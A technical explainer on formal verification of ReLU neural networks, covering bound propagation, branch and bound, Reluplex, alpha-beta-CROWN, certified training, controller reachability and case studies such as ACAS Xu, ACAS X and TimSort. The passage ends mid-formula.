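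The claim is that y is never above 1.

### A proof by hand

The method that takes the least computation is to track the range of each value. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it neither proves nor refutes the claim. y could reach 2 only if x and −x were both 1, which is impossible, but the method can't rule this out because it tracks each range separately.

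Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem. If x is zero or positive, b is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every x, so the claim is true.

There is also a proof without cases. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) is flat as far as 0 and then climbs to 1. The straight line joining its two ends, (z + 1)/2, never passes below it. Using this line as an upper limit for both a and b gives

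y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

Unlike the ranges, these limits still contain x, so when one rises the other falls by the same amount.

Verifiers for large networks combine *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on the network's internal values that hold for a whole set of inputs. These limits can be plain ranges or, in a *linear relaxation*, straight lines that bound the output of each ReLU. If the limits don't settle whether the property holds, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and computes limits for each.

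### Straight-line limits for any ReLU

Suppose a verifier has found that the input z of a ReLU stays between l and u. If l is zero or more, the ReLU simply returns z. If u is zero or less, it always returns 0. In both situations the ReLU is *stable*, and the verifier can treat it as linear without any error. Otherwise it is *unstable*, and its output lies between two lines, which Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, define as

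αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is any number from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2 again. Its error is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). That is ½ for a range from −1 to 1 and 5 for a range from −10 to 10, so wide ranges give poor limits.

The choice of α affects the lower limit on y. Suppose we want to show that y in the example is never negative. A slope of 1 for a and 0 for b gives only y ≥ x, which still allows y to be −1. If the slopes are equal, the x terms cancel and we get y ≥ 0, the best possible lower limit.

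To find a limit on a quantity in a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from that quantity. It writes the quantity as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces each unstable ReLU with a line. For an upper limit, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until the formula contains only the network's inputs.

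The last step is easy. If the formula is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the result is at most 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, state the general rule. For a box of inputs with centre x̂ and half-widths ε, a formula w·x + c has the upper limit

w·x̂ + |w|·ε + c

where |w| means that every weight counts as positive.

Each replacement can only raise an upper limit, so the method is sound. The lines for a layer depend on l and u for each of its units, so the verifier has to compute these bounds first, starting from the layer nearest the input. A loose range in an early layer gives a loose line, which widens the ranges in later layers, so the errors tend to grow with depth.

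### Branch and bound

Line limits can't prove every true claim. The earlier toy network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), always outputs its input. When x runs from −10 to 10, plain ranges show only that y differs from x by at most 20. Lines with the best slopes reduce this bound to 5, so a verifier still can't prove that the difference never exceeds 1. If it splits on the sign of x, both ReLUs become stable in each case, and it can prove that the difference is exactly 0.

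*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier computes a lower limit on a safety margin, such as the score of the right label minus the highest score of any wrong one. If the limit is positive, the property holds. If not, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, creates two subproblems, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, and repeats the procedure on each. The subproblems form a tree, and the proof is complete when every branch ends in a subproblem with a positive limit.

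Splitting a ReLU removes its error, so the limit usually improves. In tests on five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found that the limit fell in fewer than 4% of steps down the tree. Because the limit rarely falls, their method splits several ReLUs at once and skips the subproblems in between, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30%. The tree sizes they report range from 163 to 2,535 subproblems.

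The procedure must end, because a network has a finite number of ReLUs, and once the verifier has fixed them all, a linear program remains. But n unstable ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ such programs, so the order of the splits matters. Li and colleagues give the example of two ReLUs with equal influence on the output. The input of ReLU A lies between −2 and 18, and that of ReLU B between −4 and 4. A rule that splits the widest range first would choose A. But if the limit on the margin fails at a point where A's input is 8 and B's is 0, A's upper line gives 9 instead of the true 8, while B's gives 2 instead of 0. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error at the point blocking the proof.

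A verifier can also split the box of inputs. This works well for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where halving each of the five input ranges makes only 32 smaller boxes. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving each range would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs for images.

### Exact encodings

Earlier methods used an exact solver on the whole network. Reluplex, a 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for solving linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that connects them. It finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions, then looks for a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input and changes the values so that they match. This change may create a mismatch at another ReLU, so the solver continues. It splits a ReLU into cases only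 after correcting that same ReLU several times.

The network y = a + b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), shows why the solver sometimes has to split a problem into cases. Suppose we ask whether y can reach 1.1. The values x = 0, a = 1.1 and b = 0 add up correctly, but ReLU(0) is 0, so a is wrong. Setting a to 0 forces b up to 1.1, and now b is wrong. Raising x to 1.1 to match a would take x outside its range. After a few such rounds, the solver splits on the sign of x. If x is zero or positive, then b = 0 and y = x, which can't be 1.1, and if x is negative, then a = 0 and y = −x, which can't be 1.1 either, so no counterexample exists.

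This laziness is how Reluplex got by with so few splits when it proved property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks.

Another exact encoding uses *mixed-integer programming*, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output h, it adds a switch δ that is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last condition becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z makes h equal to z. If δ = 0, the third condition becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0. The rest of the network is already linear, and a general-purpose solver can find the exact maximum of any output.

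Such solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Then h is largest when its two upper limits are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as before. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the same relaxation as a branch-and-bound verifier, but it usually solves a full linear program for each subproblem, which gives tighter limits but takes longer.

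Tight bounds l and u help here too. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1 but the encoding allows −1,000 to 1,000, setting the switch to 0.5 lets the output reach 500 when the input is 0.

### Inside α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly competition in 2025 and 2026, combines most of these techniques. It first searches for a counterexample, because finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary. Next it computes line limits with the CROWN algorithm, which works backwards through the layers as described above. If these limits don't settle the question, it improves them by adjusting the slopes α of the lower lines. Each unstable ReLU can have its own slope, and the program adjusts the slopes together by following the gradient, much as training adjusts weights. If the property is still undecided, it starts branch and bound.

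SuperSimple, a minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, uses only the steps that come before branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple handled fewer of the benchmarks and the makers of several benchmarks had removed problems that CROWN could solve on its own.

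The β in the name refers to a way of using the information from a split. Take the toy network whose output equals its input, with x from −10 to 10, and suppose the verifier has fixed ReLU(x) as on. Then y − x = −ReLU(−x). The upper line for ReLU(−x) is (10 − x)/2, so

y − x ≥ (x − 10)/2

At x = −10 this limit is −10, which is useless. But x can't be negative in this subproblem, since ReLU(x) is on. The verifier can therefore subtract βx from the limit for any β that is zero or more, because this never raises the limit when x is zero or positive. With β = ½, the x cancels and the limit becomes −5 for every x. A real network has a β for every split ReLU, and the verifier searches for good values for all of them.

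A limit of −5 still doesn't prove that y and x differ by at most 1. The remaining error arises because the upper line for ReLU(−x) still assumes that −x can be anything from −10 to 10, although −x is never positive in this subproblem. Recomputing every range after every split would fix this, but Zhou and colleagues explain that verifiers usually keep the ranges from the start because recomputing takes too long. For one network with three hidden layers, it can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

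*Domain clipping*, which Kaulen and colleagues list as new in the 2025 version of α,β-CROWN, is a faster remedy. It uses the known conditions to shrink the box of inputs, then re-evaluates the stored formulas over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10. In the toy example, the box shrinks to the range from 0 to 10, so ReLU(−x) is always off and the difference between y and x is 0.

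With several inputs, clipping narrows the range of one input at a time. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, then x₁ can't be above 0, because x₂ is at least −1. The same limit applies to x₂, so the new box has a quarter of the old area. The verifier can also use conditions on the output, cutting away any part of the box that the line limit shows is safe and working on the rest.

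Zhou and colleagues also offer a more thorough version, complete clipping, which uses the conditions to tighten the range of each selected unit directly. In their results, solving fewer subproblems did not always take less time.

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, box clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
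| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on the controllers but reduced the verifier's running time by only about a quarter, and it made the verifier slower on the computer-system networks.

The line limits treat each ReLU separately, so they allow combinations of values that the network can't produce. A *cutting plane* is an extra inequality that is true of the network and rules out some of these combinations. In the toy network, the inequality a − b ≤ x always holds, and adding it proves at once that y is never above x. Finding useful cuts in a large network takes time. For one image classifier in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where at most 53% of images could be proved, cuts raised the share with a proof from 42% to 48%, but the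 average time per proved image rose from 4 seconds to 9.

All of this depends on graphics processors (GPUs), because computing line limits consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, and a GPU can do this for a large batch of subproblems at once. The controller run without clipping in the table processed more than a million subproblems per second. General-purpose solvers for linear programs are poorly suited to such batches. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a leading commercial solver took 2.47 seconds for a round of tightening that their GPU method did in 0.0028 seconds with similar accuracy, even though they stopped the solver after ten steps. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can still pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver after computing tight values for l and u.

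### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. *Certified training* adds a loss for the worst outputs that bound propagation can't rule out when the input changes slightly. It usually computes these bounds with the fast method of tracking ranges, because training repeats the calculation millions of times. To reduce the extra loss, training has to keep the ranges inside the network narrow, which leaves fewer ReLUs unstable and makes the remaining errors in the bounds smaller.

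Training a network this way makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks that the competition organiser Konstantin Kaulen trained with a current method of this kind. The allowed change applies to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label.

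| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinarily trained networks have exceeded 90% accuracy on it for years. With an allowed change of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness scale, accuracy falls to 57%, and the guarantee covers only about a third of the images.

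The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one for changes of 2/255, but it might be more robust. The verifier ran out of time on 1,433 of the wide network's 10,000 images, leaving their properties undecided. If every undecided property were true, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Kaulen argues that verification time has become a major bottleneck in this line of research.

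Certified training probably lowers accuracy so much because the loss penalises the verifier's overestimates as well as the network's own errors. A network may behave correctly on all small changes to an image while its computed ranges remain wide, as with the toy network y = a + b, whose computed range reaches 2 although its output never exceeds 1. Training to narrow these ranges pushes the weights away from such solutions even when they are safe.

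### Controllers in a loop

A proof about a controller's behaviour over time has to follow a set of states through many steps. *Reachability analysis* starts with a set that contains every possible initial state, computes a set that contains every possible state one step later, and repeats the computation for a chosen number of steps. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the property holds.

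Each set is slightly too large, and the next calculation starts from that enlarged set, so the errors accumulate. Suppose s is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and at each step a small network steers by

u = −½ (ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s))

Here u always equals −s/2, so the new distance s + u is half the old one. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each value does not account for how u depends on s. If s is within ±r, it computes that u is within ±r/2 and that s + u is within ±1.5r. Its computed range therefore grows by half at each step, even though the real distance halves.

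Line limits give a tighter range. With lower slopes of ½, they show that u is within r/4 of −s/2, so the new distance is within ±0.75r. The table tracks all three methods from a starting distance within ±1.

| Steps | True limit | Line limits, slope ½ | Plain ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.056 | 58 |

If the car must stay within ±2, plain ranges fail to prove it by the second step, when they reach ±2.25. The line limits do prove it, although after ten steps they are 58 times too large. (Slopes chosen for this particular sum would give the exact answer, but in a larger network there may be no choice that does.)

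Verifiers reduce the accumulation by describing the sets with shapes that fit more tightly than boxes. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses *zonotopes*, which are boxes stretched, tilted or flattened by a linear formula. A zonotope can record that u falls as s rises. The verifier can also split the initial set into small pieces, or treat several steps as one long network so that it doesn't have to enclose the states in between. The long network is harder to check, since ten steps of a controller with 300 ReLUs contain 3,000.

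A proof using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step, avoids the accumulation because it covers only one step, but it must hold for every state in a large region. Zhou and colleagues proved such a property for the controller of a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. The proof took 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems with complete clipping, and 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems with box clipping. Without clipping, the verifier had not finished after three days. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours.

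### How far proofs reach now

The competition is a reasonable measure of what verifiers can do in limited time. In 2025 and 2026, each tool ran on a rented machine with at most one GPU. Verifiers have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools each decided all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

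The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on this and other benchmarks from 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
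| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | about 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16 is an image classifier from 2014. Each of its 18 properties concerns one photograph and allows small changes to anywhere from one to all of the photograph's 150,528 pixel values. Each proof applies only to that photograph, and a change that a person would consider minor, such as moving the camera, can easily fall outside the allowed changes.

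Vision transformers apply the design behind language models to images. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, and their makers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow each pixel value to change by 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. But the benchmark's makers had removed any image for which they found a counterexample, so the benchmark can't reliably expose a wrong proof.

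One reason transformers are difficult is that they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If p and q lie between 0 and 1, the best linear limits on their product are

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ pq ≤ min(p, q)

At p = q = ½, these limits allow any value from 0 to ½, while the true product is ¼. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its error, but halving the range of p only halves the largest gap between the limits. Some error remains after any number of splits, so a property that holds by a tiny margin may stay undecided.

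### Why size is a poor measure of difficulty

The smallest network in the table has 275 parameters, and the largest, VGGNet16, has about 500,000 times as many. Yet only two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, proved any of the smallest network's 68 stability properties, while four tools proved most or all of VGGNet16's properties.

The size of the input region is part of the explanation. A small change to a photograph may leave most ReLUs in a large network stable, which makes the network nearly linear for those inputs, however many parameters it has. Stable ReLUs cause no error. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters against camera movements. Several tools proved more than 90 of its 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The drone controller's properties cover whole bands of states, in which many more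 of its ReLUs can switch.

A property is also harder to prove when its margin, the gap between the network's worst output and the required limit, is small. For the network y = a + b, plain ranges are enough to prove y ≤ 2, but proving y ≤ 1 requires lines or a split, because y reaches 1. Stability properties often have very small margins. The Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, but it barely falls near the target, where the state barely moves, so a small error in the computed limits can hide the decrease.

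Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that separates difficulty from what a network computes. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more unstable ReLUs. One can see how this is possible from the toy network. If z always lies between 1 and 5, then ReLU(z) is stable and equals z. But z also equals

ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. The rewritten network has only slightly more parameters and violates exactly the same properties, yet a verifier may need many more splits to prove the ones that hold. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN still proved all 96 true properties, but PyRAT, a French verifier that matched it on ACAS Xu, proved only 70.

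The number of inputs is no better a guide to whether a verifier can handle a particular network. The two-level lattice networks have only two inputs, and five tools, including the sampling tool SobolBox, answered every problem about them correctly, even though the largest network has 67 million parameters, many of them zero. The drone controller has six inputs, but only two of those five tools proved any of its properties. A first pass of bound propagation is more informative because it shows how many ReLUs are unstable over the chosen region and how far the computed limit is from proving the property.

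## Why proof attempts turn up unsafe cases

People who set out to prove that a system is safe often find an input on which it isn't, mainly because a proof has to account for every input. A random test finds a failure with a probability equal to the failing region's share of the input distribution, so any practical number of tests will probably miss a small enough region. In a proof, if the safety claim is false, at least one case can't be completed, and that case contains a failing input.

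### A case that won't close

Suppose someone claims that the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, never outputs more than 0.999. The claim fails only when x is within 0.001 of −1 or 1. These values make up one thousandth of the range, so random testing finds a counterexample once in 1,000 tries on average.

A verifier instead splits the inputs by the sign of x. When x is zero or positive, y equals x, so its highest value is 1, at x = 1. This is above the claimed limit of 0.999, so the proof fails for this case and the solver returns x = 1 as a counterexample. If the limit were 0.999999, random testing would need a thousand times as many tests, while the solver would do the same work.

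Proof attempts also turn up unsafe cases in larger networks because the cases together cover every input. In branch and bound, some subproblem always contains any counterexample that exists, and a sound verifier can't prove that subproblem safe. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU in it as active or inactive, solving the remaining linear program gives an actual input that violates the property. A case still unproven midway through a run is much weaker evidence of a violation, since cases also stay unproven when the property is true until the bounds are tight enough.

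Small regions become much harder to hit with random tests as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network has five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, and fails only in a box one hundredth as wide as the range of each input. The box fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the input space, so about 3 × 10¹⁰ random tests are needed for a 95% chance of hitting it. At a million tests per second, that takes a little over eight hours. With ten inputs, a box of the same relative width fills 10⁻²⁰ of the space, and the search would take about 9.5 million years. For a 28 by 28 image, even a box half as wide as the range of each pixel fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of the space.

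A verifier that halves input ranges needs about seven halvings to narrow one input to a hundredth of its range, because 2⁷ = 128. For five inputs that makes 35 halvings. If every piece without a failure could be proved safe immediately, the verifier would examine only 71 subproblems. This rarely happens in practice, because the safe pieces may need many further splits, and in the worst case the number of pieces becomes enormous. But as a failing box shrinks, the number of halvings needed to reach it grows only logarithmically, whereas the number of random tests needed to hit it grows in inverse proportion to its volume.

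### From an open case to a diagnosis

Verifiers usually work with a simplified model of the network, so the input that blocks a proof may be harmless. The next step is to run the real network on that input.

Li and colleagues find such an input almost for free. A verifier that uses line limits has already computed a formula that the safety margin can't fall below, such as

margin ≥ 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1

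If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, this formula is lowest when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, which gives −2 − 3 + 1 = −4. In general, the minimum occurs when each input with a positive weight takes its lowest value and each input with a negative weight takes its highest. The verifier then runs the network on that input. If the actual margin is zero or negative, the input is a genuine counterexample and the search ends. If the margin is positive, the counterexample is spurious and the verifier has to refine its model.

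For example, suppose we want to prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is never negative, and the verifier uses the loose lower bound y ≥ x. This bound allows y = −1 at x = −1, so the verifier returns x = −1 as a candidate counterexample. Running the network on that input gives y = 1, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier can then prove the claim by treating positive and negative x separately.

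A spurious counterexample shows where the model is too loose, and Li and colleagues use it to choose the next ReLU to split. They considered finding candidate counterexamples with a gradient attack, but a failed attack ends at a safe input, which doesn't show what to refine.

This cycle of guessing, checking and refining is older than neural network verification. Urban and Miné describe its use at Microsoft to check Windows device drivers, where a tool extracts a simplified model from a program's source code and adds detail whenever a proof fails. They warn that the refinement never ends for some programs. It must end for a ReLU network, because the network has a finite number of ReLUs to split.

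Once someone has a genuine counterexample, they still have to work out what is wrong. The network may need retraining, but the property may also be too strict, or the input region may include situations that can't occur. Donaldson describes a project in which his group and engineers at Google wrote a formal model of the rules for SPIR-V, an intermediate language that compilers use for graphics programs. They compared the model with the written specification, several test suites, an official checking tool and the engineers' own judgement. Each disagreement meant that at least one of these was wrong, and sometimes it was the model. The group eventually found simpler rules, which became part of the specification, and fixed errors in the tests and the checking tool.

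Donaldson says that when a person adds annotations to a program and a solver tries to complete the proof, a failure gives little guidance on what to change. GPUVerify, his tool for programs on graphics processors, could report a possible conflict between two threads that at first looked just like a real bug. The user then had to find out whether the program was faulty or the tool had failed to find the right intermediate step.

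### When the solver runs out of time

A timeout is not evidence that a property is true, even if the solver has searched for days without finding a counterexample. A long run of random tests without a failure would at least suggest that no counterexample exists, but a solver doesn't draw its cases at random. The cases still open at the end are the ones that were hardest to resolve or that the solver hadn't reached, and they may well be the ones with the smallest margins, where a violation is most likely.

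The completed cases are still proofs. If a verifier splits the input ranges and proves the property for boxes that fill 99.9% of the region, an input drawn uniformly from that region has at most a 0.1% chance of failing. This limit is certain, unlike a confidence bound from sampling. Such a limit is harder to get from a verifier that splits on ReLUs, because the resulting pieces have irregular shapes whose volumes are hard to compute.

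In 2017, Reluplex timed out on the seventh ACAS Xu property, which requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The property concerns only one network but covers the full range of all five inputs. By 2026, three tools could decide it in under two minutes, so the timeout reflected the solver's limits and was not evidence about whether the network satisfied the property.

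### What Reluplex found in ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 171 combinations of a property and a network. It proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on five.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours on decided problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear" scores below a fixed limit for a distant, slow intruder | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. "Clear" is never the worst advice for a distant, slow intruder | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
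| 3. No "clear" for an intruder coming straight at the aircraft | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. No "clear" for a slower intruder straight ahead, flying away | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. Expected advice in four particular regions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. "Clear" or "weak left" after a previous "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Thirty-five of the 36 refutations concern property 2. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so if the last advisory was a turn, they may keep recommending one even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that people later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the proof attempt had exposed a requirement that was too strict.

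In a well-known success, Reluplex found an actual error in a network while checking Property 8. This property covers encounters in which the intruder is behind the aircraft and to its right, flies in nearly the same direction, and is well separated vertically. After a "weak left" advisory, the network should either continue with "weak left" or give "clear of conflict". After about 117,000 splits, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, contradicting the lookup table it was supposed to replace. The developers planned to retrain the network. However, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so Reluplex didn't find an error that testing had missed.

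The same study checked whether small changes to five arbitrarily chosen inputs could alter one network's advice. For one input, Reluplex found changes that altered the advice at three sizes, in 24, 135 and 239 seconds. For another, it took about four hours to prove that no change up to the largest size could do so. A solver can stop at the first counterexample but has to check every case to prove safety, so a proof attempt may expose a problem long before it could have finished.

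### Comparing ACAS X with a proof

The airliner version of ACAS X gives a pilot vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend". Like ACAS Xu, it relies on a precomputed table of scores, produced by an optimisation that weighs the risk of a near collision against disturbance to the pilot. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that proving the system safe directly from this table would involve at least half a trillion cases.

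In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues avoided those cases by starting from the motion of the aircraft. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents every near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). They then proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with separate decisions.

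A simple encounter shows how a safe region works. Two aircraft fly level at the same height, straight towards each other, and one pilot receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot reacts immediately, the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after about 3 seconds, having gained 39 feet. From then on, its height after t seconds is at least

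25t − 39 feet

The aircraft is more than 100 feet above the intruder once t exceeds 139/25, or about 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder will take at least that long to come within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the requirement rises to about 10.6 seconds. The full model also allows the pilot to descend during the delay, accelerating at up to a third of gravity, and in that worst case the aircraft needs about 30 seconds.

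"Clear of conflict" needs a different rule because it doesn't ask the pilot to do anything. The system can issue new advice every second, so "clear" counts as safe in the model only if some other advisory will still be safe one second later. This rule catches table entries that delay another advisory too long, even if nothing dangerous happens during that second.

Once the researchers had proved which regions were safe, they could compare them with the table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) made this comparison for a newer version of the system in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Its scores come from two linked tables with about 700,000 and 38 million points. A computer checked only a few inequalities at each grid point to determine whether the advice lay within the corresponding safe region. Parts of the table were provably safe,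 but the researchers also found situations in which following the advice could lead to a near collision. They passed these to the ACAS X developers, with whom they were working closely.

These mismatches are better evidence for the value of proof than the ACAS Xu refutations, because they concern whether the aircraft stay apart, which is the property people care about. They still need interpretation. In some encounters the aircraft are already too close for any advice to help. The model also rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even though ACAS X might prevent the near collision by strengthening or reversing the advisory a few seconds later. Finally, the comparison leaves out corrections the system makes during flight, for example near the ground.

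Advice inside a safe region could also fail in practice, because the theorem assumes perfect sensors, aircraft that don't turn, and an intruder that never changes its vertical speed. The 2021 work addresses part of this by modelling the encounter as a game in which more than one participant can make independent decisions. Jeannin and colleagues suggest that their approach could also work for systems based on machine learning. For ACAS Xu, that would mean proving which advice keeps the aircraft apart, then using a network verifier to check that the network gives that advice.

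### Where proof followed testing

The clearest comparisons of proof and testing come from systems that people had already tested or attacked. In work first released in 2017, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used mixed-integer programming to check classifiers of handwritten digits. On one network trained to resist small changes, they found a harmful change for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. A strong gradient attack had found most, but not all, of those counterexamples. Their method also found more than the attack did on the other networks they tested. The advantage was modest, and much of the method's value lay in proving that the remaining images were safe.

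People have found more surprising errors in ordinary software by trying to prove it correct. TimSort is a sorting routine in Java's standard library. It finds stretches of an array that are already in order, keeps a list of their lengths, and merges neighbouring stretches so that each length on the list is greater than the sum of the next two. This rule keeps the list short, so Java reserves only a few dozen places for it. In 2015, de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove the routine correct and couldn't show that the rule always held.

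Suppose the list contains 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a stretch of length 30 arrives. The routine merges 25 and 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks the end of the list, finds that 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and stops. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the rule no longer holds for the first three lengths. The researchers used this flaw to construct an array of about 67 million elements that overflowed the list and crashed the program. A randomly filled array would almost never do this, and programmers had used the routine for years without noticing the flaw. After adding the missing check, the researchers could complete the proof.

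Defect counts from the operating-system kernel seL4 allow a rough comparison of testing and proof. Testing had found 16 defects in its C code, and the proof found another 144. Most were slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the design, because an earlier stage of the proof had already dealt with flaws in the design. The comparison is uneven because the proof took far more effort than the tests. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, according to Donaldson, and its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines. A team that put the same effort into testing would surely have found more than 16 defects, though nobody knows how many.

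In 2017, Selsam, Liang and Dill brought this kind of proof to machine learning with Certigrad, a training system written in the proof assistant Lean. Its main theorem states that the gradients the system samples are correct on average. A mistake in a gradient is easy to miss in testing, because a network with slightly wrong gradients often still learns, only less well. In Certigrad, such a mistake would make the theorem false and the proof impossible to complete. But the proof covers only the training procedure, and a correctly trained network can still give unsafe answers.

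### Would a good search have found them anyway?

Random testing is a weak way to find unsafe cases. A search that follows the gradient reaches x = 1 in the two-ReLU network within a few steps, and would do so just as easily if the limit were 0.999999. This is why verifiers such as α,β-CROWN begin with this kind of search, called an attack. A developer who mainly wants to find bugs may reasonably stop after the attack.

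Donaldson's career supports this objection. After years of work on GPUVerify, which found several real conflicts between threads, he turned to random testing of the compilers for the same kind of program. An undergraduate in his group built a tool that generated random programs and compared the results from different compilers. It found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial compilers, and produced no false alarms. A later tool found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the group tested. The two approaches examined different software, and Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a method finds depends partly on how reliable the software already was. But he also found testing far easier to apply to large systems.

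A gradient search has a blind spot, though, when nothing nearby points towards the failure. Let x run from 0 to 1, and consider the network

y = 2,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501)]

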